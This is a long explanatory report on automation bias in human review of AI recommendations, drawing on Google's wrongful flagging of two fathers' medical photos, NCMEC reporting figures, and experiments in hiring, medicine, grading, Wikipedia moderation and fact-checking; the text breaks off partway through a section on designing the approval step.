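In August 2022, The New York Times reported on two fathers, in San Francisco and Houston, whose photographs Google had wrongly treated as child abuse. Each had photographed his young son's genitals because of a medical problem. The San Francisco father took his pictures in February 2021, after a nurse asked for them before a video consultation. His phone copied them to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google reported him and closed his account, so he lost his emails, contacts and family photographs. The police searched his data, found no crime and closed the case, but Google refused to restore the account. The Houston police also cleared the other father, and he didn't get his account back either.

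People at Google had reviewed the San Francisco father's photographs. The company said afterwards that the reviewers hadn't seen a rash or redness, and that it consulted paediatricians so that reviewers could recognise medical images. It also pointed to a video, found later in his account, of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman.

The reviewers were apparently deciding whether the pictures met the legal definition of CSAM. Under the industry categories Berzon lists, an image of a young child who isn't involved in a sex act counts only if it is a "lascivious exhibition". A close-up of a toddler's groin might be that or a medical record, depending on why somebody took it. The reviewers could have learned the reason from the nurse's request, but nothing in the public account suggests they saw it when they first judged the pictures.

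The first mistake therefore looks more like the result of a missing fact than of automation bias. Google could have tested this by having other reviewers judge the same pictures without knowing they had been flagged. If most of them had also called the pictures abusive, Google could have ruled out the flag as the cause. If most had cleared them, the flag had probably influenced the original reviewers. Showing another group the nurse's message as well would have shown how many mistakes the missing context caused.

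The father had told Google about the doctor before his appeal failed, so missing information doesn't explain the decision. Google had some reason to be sceptical, since anyone caught with such images can claim a medical purpose. But the clinic could have confirmed his story, and the police later investigated him far more thoroughly than a reviewer could. Either Google's staff didn't believe this evidence, or the process gave them no way to act on it.

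Google also treated the report and the closure as one decision. The law required Google to report the images once its reviewers believed they were illegal, but the reporting rule didn't require it to delete years of family photographs. It could have suspended the account until the police had finished investigating. OpenAI now uses a milder first step when ChatGPT flags an attempt to find or create abusive material. It removes the conversation and pauses the user's access for 24 hours, so an innocent user flagged by mistake loses access for a day. It keeps longer restrictions, account closure and reports to the authorities for repeated violations.

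### Twenty-one million reports

The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million files. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the reports. NCMEC identified more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger, and useless reports make these harder to find.

NCMEC calls a report a "referral" if it contains enough information for the police to act, usually including details about the user, the imagery and a possible location. "Informational" reports contain too little information or concern viral images that many people have already reported. NCMEC counted more than 18.8 million referrals and 4.5 million informational reports, which is about two million more than the total number of reports, so it may have counted some twice.

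More than 10% of company reports, over 2.1 million, lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. Amazon AI Services alone sent about 1.1 million reports after it detected possible CSAM in data for training AI models. None of these named a location or suspect, and NCMEC told Senator Charles Grassley that "zero" were actionable, according to The Washington Times (2026). NCMEC says that reports from Amazon, Grindr and xAI improved in early 2026.

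Human review of the images would hardly have helped with Amazon's reports, because a reviewer could have confirmed that each image showed abuse and the police would still not have known whom to look for. Companies therefore need to check, before they send a report, whether the image is abusive and whether the report includes details of who uploaded it, when and from where. Software can do much of the second check.

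Runway, which makes AI video tools, reviews every flagged item by hand, according to its *Our Approach to Child Safety*. It sent NCMEC 516 reports in 2025. Under the same policy, the largest platforms would have to review millions of files.

### What reviewers have to see

If reviewers spent ten seconds on each of the 29.4 million images that companies reported in 2025, and a minute on each of the 26.3 million videos, the work would take about 520,000 hours. That would occupy about 310 people reviewing for 32 hours a week all year. The industry could afford to pay them, but each reviewer would see nearly 180,000 files a year, most of them suspected abuse.

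OpenAI's classifier reduces reviewers' workload more than their exposure to abusive images. In the earlier example, reviewers judge 520 images instead of 1,000, but they still see the same 100 abusive ones. If a company responds by halving its review team, each remaining reviewer sees about twice as many abusive images as before.

For each abuse image a reviewer sees, checking new images improves accuracy far more than checking matches to known ones. At fal, reviewers who checked 100 high-confidence flags saw 72 new abuse images and could stop up to 28 doubtful reports, a ratio of about 2.6 abuse images per doubtful report. If one hash match in 1,000 were wrong (a hypothetical rate), reviewers would have to look at 999 abuse images to stop one mistaken report.

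Repeated viewing also affects the children in the images. Pictures of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in reports to NCMEC. Three careful reviews can put an image on the hash list, after which software can recognise exact copies without anyone at a company looking again. The *Wilson* ruling gives companies a reason to open exact copies anyway, because it makes a report more useful to the police if an employee has viewed that particular copy. For exact copies of known images, it would probably be better for the police to seek a warrant based on the match, provided companies explain their matching better than Google did in Wilson's case.

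## How people respond to a machine's recommendation

A mistake is automation bias only if the machine's output helped to cause it. Google's reviewers might have misjudged the San Francisco father's photographs even if software hadn't flagged them, so their mistake may not be an example of automation bias.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a reviewer follows wrong advice, such as by closing an account on the software's recommendation although the messages in front of her are clearly harmless. In an error of omission, she misses something the software didn't flag. If the software highlights an insult in a long conversation but not a suicide threat ten messages later, a reviewer who reads only the highlighted part will miss the threat.

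This research began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had people perform simulated flight tasks and gave some of them a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its instructions even when fully reliable instruments contradicted them. People without the aid did better on the monitoring task.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and linked automation bias to complacency, which means checking a system less because it usually works. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they argue that both are problems of attention. People can't check everything, so they put little effort into checking the parts that a machine seems to have covered.

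Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first suggestion one sees, can mislead even a reviewer who checks the software's recommendation. Suppose the software rates the severity of a threat at 8 out of 10, and a reviewer who would have chosen 4 on her own chooses 6. She has read the message and disagreed with the software, but its rating still influenced hers. More time might not correct this, though it would help a complacent reviewer.

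People can also ignore good advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that false alarms often cause this. A reviewer who has opened fifty mistaken suicide alerts may dismiss the next one unread. Earlier research found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it makes fewer mistakes than people do.

### What counts as evidence of bias

A high rate of agreement with the software doesn't prove that a reviewer is biased. Suppose the software makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers check them all.

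| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 900 of 900 | 840 of 900 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Agreement with the software | 92% | 92% |
| Reviewer's mistakes | 20 | 140 |

A corrects most of the software's mistakes, while B makes more mistakes than the software would have made alone.

B might have made many of the 80 wrong approvals without the software's advice, because the software's mistakes may be in cases that anybody would find hard. As with the father's photographs, this can be tested by having similar reviewers judge the same 100 cases without any recommendation. If they get 75 wrong, the advice accounts for only about five of B's mistakes, but if they get ten wrong, it accounts for about 70.

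Many experiments compare wrong advice with correct advice rather than with no advice, which makes the harm look bigger. Suppose people get 70% of cases right on their own, 90% with correct advice and 50% with wrong advice. The gap between the two kinds of advice is 40 points, but wrong advice lowered accuracy by only 20. The other 20 points are the amount by which correct advice raised it.

### A biased hiring assistant

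In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five job candidates for an interview. Four candidates had similar qualifications; two of them were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes per job and made their first choice without a recommendation, for comparison. In the next three rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI, which was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. After exclusions, 1,526 choices remained.

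Since participants picked three people, they usually had to favour one group. The table shows how often they picked more white candidates than others, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

The often-quoted figure of 90% applies to severe bias in high-status jobs. Under moderate bias, participants matched the AI's proportions almost exactly. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants did so 75% of the time. Even people who called the recommendations poor changed their choices considerably when the AI severely favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs.

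This is strong evidence that the recommendations influenced people, but weaker evidence that people fail to notice mistakes. The candidates were equally qualified, so no single choice was wrong, and letting a recommendation settle a tie is reasonable enough. The harm appears only over many choices, when ties always go to the same group. The participants were paid online volunteers with no company to answer to. A professional recruiter might resist more, and would probably resist a recommendation to reject a clearly better candidate.

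### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Medical cases usually have a correct answer, so researchers can plant mistakes and count how many doctors follow them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate the models' answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

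About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points.

The control group received correct advice rather than no advice, so part of this gap may exist because the other doctors lacked that help. That part could be small, though. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' reasoning compared with conventional resources.

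An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating, which was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped a great deal, but the experts still misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Here too, the baseline is accuracy with correct advice.

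In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' answers before and after they saw an AI system's answer. Forty-six doctors, most of them experienced in dermatology, first answered 16 questions each. They then saw the AI system's answers with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answers, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

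Whether a source seemed to support the AI's answer made a large difference.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: doctor adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The doctors did well overall because the bottom row covers only 48 of their 736 decisions. That is a small sample, and the researchers did not assign convincing sources at random, so mistakes that come with a convincing source may also be harder to spot for other reasons. Doctors who have already committed to an answer may resist wrong advice better than reviewers who see the recommendation first.

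Advice can also introduce more mistakes than it corrects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's answer 67 times, which corrected a mistake in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. The paper puts automation bias at 7%, which is the 38 new mistakes as a share of all 560 assessments. The share of wrong recommendations that misled an expert must be higher, because the 560 include cases in which the AI was right.

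### Whether it matters that the adviser is a machine

Wrong advice can mislead people whether it comes from a person or a machine, so Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, 2026) isolated the effect of the machine by giving Greek teachers the same wrong advice under two labels. Each of the 1,339 teachers saw one exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist marking each of its five answers as correct or incorrect. In the harsh version, four answers were correct, so the fair score was 8. In the lenient version, one was correct, so the fair score was 2. Half the teachers read that a colleague had proposed the score, and the others read that an AI system had.

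The researchers measured how far each teacher's own score was from the fair one. In the harsh version, the average distance was 1.39 points when the proposal was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 points, or 14% more, when it was labeled as an AI's. The researchers' headline figure of 22% comes from a regression, which estimates the difference at 0.30 points. In the lenient version, the label made no significant difference.

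The label therefore had a modest effect, at most about a third of a point on a ten-point scale. Most of the gap between the teachers' scores and the fair score appeared even when the proposal came from a colleague. The teachers may have anchored on the proposed 5, but the experiment had no group without a proposed score, so some may instead have disagreed with the checklist.

The teachers deferred to the AI even though they rated it as less fair, less competent and less accountable than a colleague, Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026) in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The researchers attribute more than half of the effect to the AI's perceived ability and responsibility, which is hard to reconcile with these low ratings. They suggest that a strict score made the AI look rigorous. If moderators react similarly, they would be more likely to accept a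 wrongful removal than a wrongful recommendation to leave a violation up, but the experiment did not test this.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* also summarises a similar, earlier comparison that Gaube and colleagues ran with doctors. People had written all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors less accurate whichever label it had. The Greek teachers also treated the labels alike in the lenient version, so the two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Much of what people call automation bias is probably a general reluctance to depart from a proposal that has already been made.

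### Checking extracted figures

The task in *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), is closer to the work of reviewers who check software's output all day. The researchers asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person marked ten figures as correct or incorrect. The figures were presented as "according to the AI", but the researchers had written them. The first three were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers measured performance on the other seven, four of which were wrong.

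Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half, so they missed more of the AI's mistakes but also changed fewer figures that were already right. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, though the difference disappeared in a regression. Making a recommendation more work to reject therefore changes the kind of mistakes people make more than the number. This could still be serious for a platform, because a wrongly approved police referral does more harm than an unnecessary second look.

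A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% didn't measurably improve accuracy, but the reward was small and unlikely, so the result is weak evidence about professionals who could lose their jobs over a mistake. People who saw three correct figures at the start were not measurably more trusting afterwards than those who saw three wrong ones.

The kind of mistake mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of mistakes they could recognise only by understanding the reporting rules. This may not be automation bias, because the study had no group without suggestions, and people who had to find those figures themselves might have broken the same rules.

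Participants with a more negative view of AI were more accurate, because they missed fewer mistakes. But the design favoured suspicious participants, because four of the seven figures were wrong. Rejecting every figure would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for accepting every figure. If only 5% of the figures had been wrong, the sceptics' unnecessary corrections might have outweighed the mistakes they caught.

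### Too much weight or too little

Other experiments find that people give software too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, showed AI predictions to professional radiologists and found no improvement on average. The radiologists underweighted the predictions and treated them as independent of their own information, although two judgements of the same image are likely to share mistakes.

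A person can give a machine's advice too little weight because she doubts the software or because she overrates her own judgement. Suppose half the messages of a certain kind are real threats. For one such message, a reviewer's reading alone makes "harmless" three times as likely as "threat", while the software's score, which is based on separate information, alone makes "threat" nine times as likely as "harmless". If she combines the two correctly, the odds of a threat are nine to three, or a 75% chance. If she ignores the software, she puts the chance at 25%. If she trusts the software but overrates her own reading as equally strong evidence, she puts it at 50%.

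One of the researchers behind a later fact-checking experiment told MIT IDE in an interview that this kind of overconfidence explained most of the underweighting in that study. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) also reports that people made less effort when the AI was confident. The same person can therefore check too little and still trust her own opinion too much.

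Findings also depend on whether researchers test good advice or bad. Somebody who gives all advice half the weight will seem stubborn when the advice is right and gullible when it is wrong. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who were wrong failed to adopt the AI's correct answer 36% of the time, which would have looked like neglect of the AI if the researchers had tested only correct advice. Doctors who were right gave up their answer for the AI's wrong one 35% of the time, which would have looked like automation bias if they had tested only wrong advice.

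*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on how well people and AI perform together, pooling 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Compared with the better of the two, combinations tended to do worse on tasks that required a decision and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also tended to do better when people alone outperformed the AI, and worse when the AI alone outperformed people.

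These averages don't measure automation bias. People working with an AI can do worse than the AI alone because they reject correct advice, or worse than they would have done alone because they accept wrong advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites medical meta-analyses from 2026 that are compatible with the overall pattern. Doctors with language models did better than doctors alone on several measures of diagnosis, although the effects varied widely and the risk of publication bias was substantial.

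### What makes people rely on software more

Expertise seems to protect people from automation bias, but its effect is hard to separate from that of motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found nine studies that reported automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their own work. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Where experts did their own kind of work and still showed bias, the evidence for it was much weaker.

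Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that a large part of the reported bias comes from participants who have no reason to check carefully. This is plausible, but a count of studies doesn't account for how large they were or how wrong the advice was, and the survey's own groups add up to ten studies with bias instead of nine. The mammogram experiment is also evidence against it, because very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions in a familiar kind of task, though no patient depended on their answers. None of these studies shows how experts behave when they are responsible for real people, as a reviewer is when deciding whether to call the police.

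The findings on workload are mixed too. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, people depend more on AI as a task involves more variables, and people tired from searching texts or images may look only at what the AI has highlighted. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not make experts give in to wrong advice more often. The rate stayed at about 7%, but their estimates were further from the truth, so an employer who tracked only the rate would have missed the harm from time pressure.

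Attitudes to AI matter, but distrust is not a reliable safeguard. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who accepted biased advice more readily also trusted medical AI more, which fits the results on greenhouse gas figures. But the Greek teachers distrusted the AI and still left more of its harsh mistakes in place. The effect was strongest for younger, more educated and more technically confident teachers, whom an employer might well choose to supervise an AI system.

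An explanation helps if it makes the software's answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations increased over-reliance in some cases, but reduced it when checking the answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. A link to the exact message that contains a threat lets a reviewer check the claim in seconds, while a fluent paragraph about the user's "escalating hostility" may only make the claim sound more convincing. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The doctors who saw cited sources could check them, but the sources still misled them when they seemed to support a wrong answer.

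How often the software is wrong may matter most, but these experiments reveal little about the effect of the error rate. Researchers plant many errors because they need enough of them to measure. The advice was wrong in 30% of the mammograms, in half of the flawed set of diagnoses and in four of the seven greenhouse gas figures. If a careful check takes three minutes, a reviewer finds a mistake every six minutes on average when half the recommendations are wrong, but only every ten hours when one in 200 is wrong. The attention explanation predicts that she will gradually stop looking, so better software could make its remaining mistakes harder to catch. A ten-question experiment is too short to show whether that happens.

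## Evidence from moderation and fact-checking

Wikipedia shows how people respond to a machine's flags in real work. Its volunteers revert, or undo, damaging edits. Between January 2019 and March 2020, 23 language editions offered their volunteers RCFilters, a tool that highlights suspicious edits in the list of recent changes. TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, measured how much the highlighting affected what volunteers reverted. Halfaker had helped develop the scoring software behind RCFilters.

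### What a flag does to an edit

The scoring software, ORES, estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, on a scale from 0 to 1. RCFilters turns the score into a coloured mark next to the edit: yellow for "maybe damaging", orange for "likely damaging" and red for "very likely damaging".

The researchers compared edits just above and just below the cut-offs, rather than all flagged and unflagged edits, because flagged edits are worse on average and volunteers would revert more of them anyway. Suppose the orange mark starts at a score of 0.60. An edit scoring 0.601 is about as likely to be damaging as one scoring 0.599, but only the first gets the mark. If volunteers revert edits just above the cut-off much more often than edits just below it, the mark must be the reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

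The method works only if nothing else changes at the cut-off. That is plausible here because the cut-offs were arbitrary, differed between language editions and moved over time, and editors could hardly control their scores. The researchers used edits within 0.03 of a cut-off and adjusted for the slight rise in damage within that range. They trust the red cut-off least because bots on some editions revert edits above it.

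The table shows their estimates for English Wikipedia of how many edits volunteers reverted within 48 hours.

| Cut-off | All editors, just below and just above | Unregistered editors | Registered editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, "maybe damaging" | 6% and 17% | 13.5% and 19.2% | 4.6% and 14.3% |
| Orange, "likely damaging" | 25% and 47% | 33.5% and 50.2% | 15.5% and 44.5% |

At the red cut-off, the rate rose only from about 73% to 80%, since volunteers were reverting most of those edits anyway.

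Flags made the most difference for registered editors. The list shows whether an editor has an account, and volunteers watch newcomers and people without accounts more closely because they break the rules more often. Below the orange cut-off, volunteers reverted unregistered editors' edits more than twice as often as registered editors' edits with similar scores, but above it the rates were close. TeBlunthuis and colleagues see this as a gain in fairness. However, the yellow flag widened the gap between registered editors with and without a profile page. At the yellow cut-off, the revert rate rose from 5.6% to 18.1% for those without a page and from 4.0% to 7.4% for those with one.

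The jump for registered editors at the orange cut-off could reflect either kind of automation bias. If 44.5% is the right share to revert, volunteers made errors of omission just below the cut-off, missing about two thirds of the damaging edits because no orange mark drew their attention to them. If 15.5% is right, about two thirds of the reverts just above the cut-off were errors of commission. The right share may lie in between, but the study can't determine it because nobody independently judged whether the edits were damaging. In either case, 29 in every 100 edits near the cut-off were kept or reverted because of a score difference that carries almost no information about the edit.

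The researchers suggest that a sorted list might be fairer than flags. Huggle, another Wikipedia tool, puts the edits most likely to be damaging at the top, so reviewers' attention declines gradually with the score instead of dropping at a cut-off.

### Why fewer contested reverts could be bad news

To judge whether flags led to better decisions, TeBlunthuis and colleagues measured how often reverts were contested, meaning that someone other than the edit's author or the volunteer who reverted it restored the edit. For unregistered editors, the share of contested reverts fell from 3.08% to 2.81% at the orange cut-off and from 3.33% to 2.92% at the red one. They found no clear effect at the yellow cut-off, and none at any cut-off for editors without a profile page.

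The researchers take the decrease as evidence that a smaller share of reverts were wrong. This is plausible if the flags led volunteers to edits that really were damaging. But the decrease could also mean that fewer people checked the reverts. Someone who sees that an edit marked orange was reverted may assume that the software and the volunteer can't both be wrong, and move on. A wrong revert would then stand because of the second reader's automation bias. The decrease at the orange cut-off is about three in every 1,000 reverts, so even a slight loss of scrutiny could explain it.

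The number of contested reverts was higher just above the orange cut-off, although the share of reverts contested was slightly lower. Of 1,000 edits by unregistered editors just below the cut-off, volunteers reverted about 335, and others contested about 10 of those reverts. Of 1,000 just above it, volunteers reverted about 502, and others contested about 14. If contested reverts are a fair measure of mistakes, a flagged edit was more likely to be wrongly reverted than an unflagged one, even though a revert of a flagged edit was slightly more likely to be right.

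Blind reviews of a sample of edits from both sides of the cut-off could settle the matter. This should be practical, since the volunteers who labelled the training data for ORES already worked without seeing who had made each edit.

Platforms that track successful appeals face the same ambiguity. If appeal reviewers can see the software's original recommendation, a falling success rate may mean that first decisions have improved or that appeal reviewers now defer to the software more often.

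### One recommendation or several arguments

A flag only indicates that something may be wrong with a post. Language models can also name the rule that the post breaks and give a reason, which makes a wrong answer more persuasive. Sekwenz and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 450 people in Germany, recruited online. The participants acted as users who report illegal posts, not as moderators who decide what to do with the reports.

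Each participant saw a feed of 12 invented posts, two of them illegal under German law. Both might show banned symbols, call for crimes, incite hatred or offer drugs for sale. For each illegal post, participants had to choose the legal provision it broke, explain the choice and propose an action. A third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one provision highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected.

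Each participant with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. The wrong advice pointed to the same provision in both formats. In the format with several arguments, that provision got the strongest support.

| | One recommendation | Arguments for and against several |
|---|---|---|
| Right provision chosen when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Right provision chosen when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
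| Median decision time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-percentage-point difference when the advice was wrong is large and has strong statistical support. The 4.7-point difference when it was right could be due to chance, and the evidence for the difference in time is borderline.

People had the most trouble with advice that was wrong but close to correct, such as treating incitement to hatred as incitement to crime. They more often noticed when the suggested provision had nothing to do with the post, so the arguments helped less in those cases.

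However, one format highlighted an answer in advance and gave a single reason, while the other highlighted none and gave arguments about several answers. The highlighting alone might have caused most of the harm. A platform could test this by giving the same single reason without highlighting an answer, which would also be cheaper than generating arguments for every rule.

These accuracy tests compare the two AI formats only with each other. They show that one format made people more vulnerable to wrong advice, but not how often the same people would have been right without any advice.

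The better format overall depends on how often the advice is wrong. The next table combines the accuracy figures for different error rates, assuming people behave the same way at each rate.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Accuracy with one recommendation | Accuracy with several arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 66% | 78% |
| 20% | 79% | 80% |
| 5% | 85% | 82% |
| 1% | 86% | 82% |

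On these figures, the arguments are better once more than about 14% of the advice is wrong. That break-even point is very uncertain because it depends on the 4.7-point difference, which could be due to chance. If the two formats work equally well when the advice is right, the arguments are better at any error rate.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide for high-stakes cases. At an error rate of 5%, 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. People would decide wrongly in 27 of those 50 cases when shown one recommendation, but in 13 when shown several arguments. If each wrong decision sends the police to an innocent person, preventing 14 of them may be worth some extra mistakes in other cases.

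The arguments did not improve the reasons participants wrote, which trained raters scored about equally in all three groups. The unaided group's average ratings were slightly lower, and the difference could be chance, so the results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that a single recommendation can make users' reasons worse than no help at all. A platform therefore can't treat a well-written justification as proof that the reviewer chose the right rule.

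Choosing a better provision did not lead to milder action either. When the wrong advice was too broad, 81.5% of people given one recommendation and 91.7% of people given several arguments chose a severe action, such as removing the post or suspending the account. The posts were illegal, so removing them was not obviously excessive, although Sekwenz and colleagues treat this result as a sign that it was. The experiment did not test wrong advice about harmless posts, the kind of error that would lead a reviewer to close an innocent person's account.

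### When people trust the AI too little

Fact-checking is easier to score than moderation, because a statement is usually true or false. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, members of the public judged statements from Wikipedia, about 65% of which were true. They could search the web and earned a bonus for each right answer. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true, which the researchers had calibrated. GPT-4o had no internet access.

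In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. They took about 40% less time when the AI gave a 100% probability that a statement was true than when it gave 50%. They still gave the AI too little weight, although their speed looks like complacency. When the AI's probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often by following it. Between those values, they did better than the AI. At 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

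Participants' overconfidence did more damage than their reduced effort. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that the reduced effort made participants' own judgement about 2.7 percentage points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false. The loss averaged over all statements was close to zero.

In September 2024, the researchers tested five ways of dividing the work. They used new participants, who judged 40 statements each. The table also shows how accurate GPT-4o was without human help. The times are averages over all statements, including those no person looked at.

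| Who decides | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, with one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| The AI if confident, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

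People who saw the AI's probability for every statement did better than people without it, but no better than the AI alone. The best arrangement let the AI decide when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people the rest, along with the AI's probability. It used less than half as much human time as having people decide everything.

When people decided only the cases in the uncertain band, hiding the AI's probability from them changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance. The effect was small because a probability near 50% gives a person little information. A platform that wants independent decisions on its hardest cases might therefore be able to hide the probability without losing accuracy. But when people had to decide every case, hiding it lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.

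The cut-offs of 33% and 69% were chosen as if all mistakes were equally bad, so they would not suit decisions about what to report to the police. The researchers' method also works for other goals, but a platform would have to measure how well its reviewers do at each score on that type of case. For attack threats, collecting enough real examples might take years.

Because GPT-4o, the AI in this experiment, is now old, Agarwal and colleagues replaced its probabilities with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, and calculated how the same arrangements would perform. With web access, the newer model alone was right 86.4% of the time. If people made every decision with its help, accuracy would fall to a predicted 83.0%. The best arrangement would pass 13.9% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, only 0.3 points above the AI alone.

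These are predictions, not results from people who used the newer model. They assume that people respond to "90% likely" the same way whichever model it comes from. People who have since grown used to better AI might follow it more closely, which would help when the AI is right and hurt when it is wrong. The researchers also checked 20 of the newer model's apparent mistakes by hand and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them, so a gain of 0.3 points is too small to mean much.

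The result also depends on what people can add. A fact-checker with a search engine can add little to a model that also has one. Human review can be worth much more when a moderator knows that a phrase is a local joke or has access to an appeal that the software did not process.

### How far this applies to paid reviewers

None of these people worked under a quota. Participants in the reporting experiment typically spent more than three minutes on a decision, and the fact-checkers averaged 47 seconds in the first round. A reviewer with a quota of 120 cases an hour has 30 seconds for each. The arguments for and against several provisions added 32 seconds to the median decision, so they would leave her no time to read the post. If she skimmed them, much of their benefit would probably disappear.

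A quota could also reverse the main finding of the fact-checking experiment. The participants had time to search for evidence and could earn more by being right, so they could easily disagree with the AI. A reviewer who falls behind whenever she questions a recommendation has much less opportunity to rely too heavily on her own judgement. Experience may matter too. Agarwal and colleagues contrast their participants, who overrated themselves, with the radiologists in the earlier study, who gave AI too little weight because they distrusted it. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities better but be less open to advice.

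The experiments were also short. The fact-checkers in the first round typically finished in 44 minutes, including training, and saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the AI. A reviewer may see thousands of recommendations a month and rarely learn which ones were wrong. Wikipedia's volunteers work in conditions closer to a reviewer's, but they choose which edits to look at and can leave a hard one to someone else. The researchers sampled edits made just after the system arrived on each edition, so the results may not describe volunteers who had used the flags for a year.

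The biggest gap in this evidence is about rare errors. The advice in the reporting experiment was wrong half the time, and GPT-4o was wrong on about 27% of the statements. Software that is wrong only once in 200 cases should make few absurd mistakes and mostly near misses. Near misses fooled people most often in the reporting experiment, so the 46% of people who resisted a wrong recommendation there could be an optimistic estimate for a reviewer late in her shift.

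The effect of Wikipedia's flags seems the most likely of these findings to carry over to review queues. It appeared in ordinary work among volunteers with no quotas, and time pressure would give reviewers even more reason to look only at what the software flags. A platform could check for this effect in its own records if it recommends removal above a certain score and reviewers also judge posts just below that score. If they remove 90% of the posts just above the cut-off and 50% of those just below, most of that difference comes from the recommendation rather than the posts.

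## How to design and test the approval step

Suppose software recommends 1,000 removals, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers approve 960 and override 40, and 30 of the overrides are correct.

| | Reviewers approve the removal | Reviewers override it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations (900) | 890 | 10 |
| Wrong recommendations (100) | 70 | 30 |

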